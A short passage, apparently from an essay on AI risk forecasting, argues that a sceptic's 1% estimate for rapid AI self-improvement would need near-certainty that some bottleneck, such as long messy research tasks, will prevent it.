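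The sceptic's figures barely change, which is reasonable if the original 1% was sound. But a probability that low requires near-certainty that some bottleneck will prevent rapid self-improvement. Possible bottlenecks are easy to name, and Naam's data suggests that long, messy research tasks may be one, but nobody has yet shown that any of them is strong enough to justify a 1% estimate.
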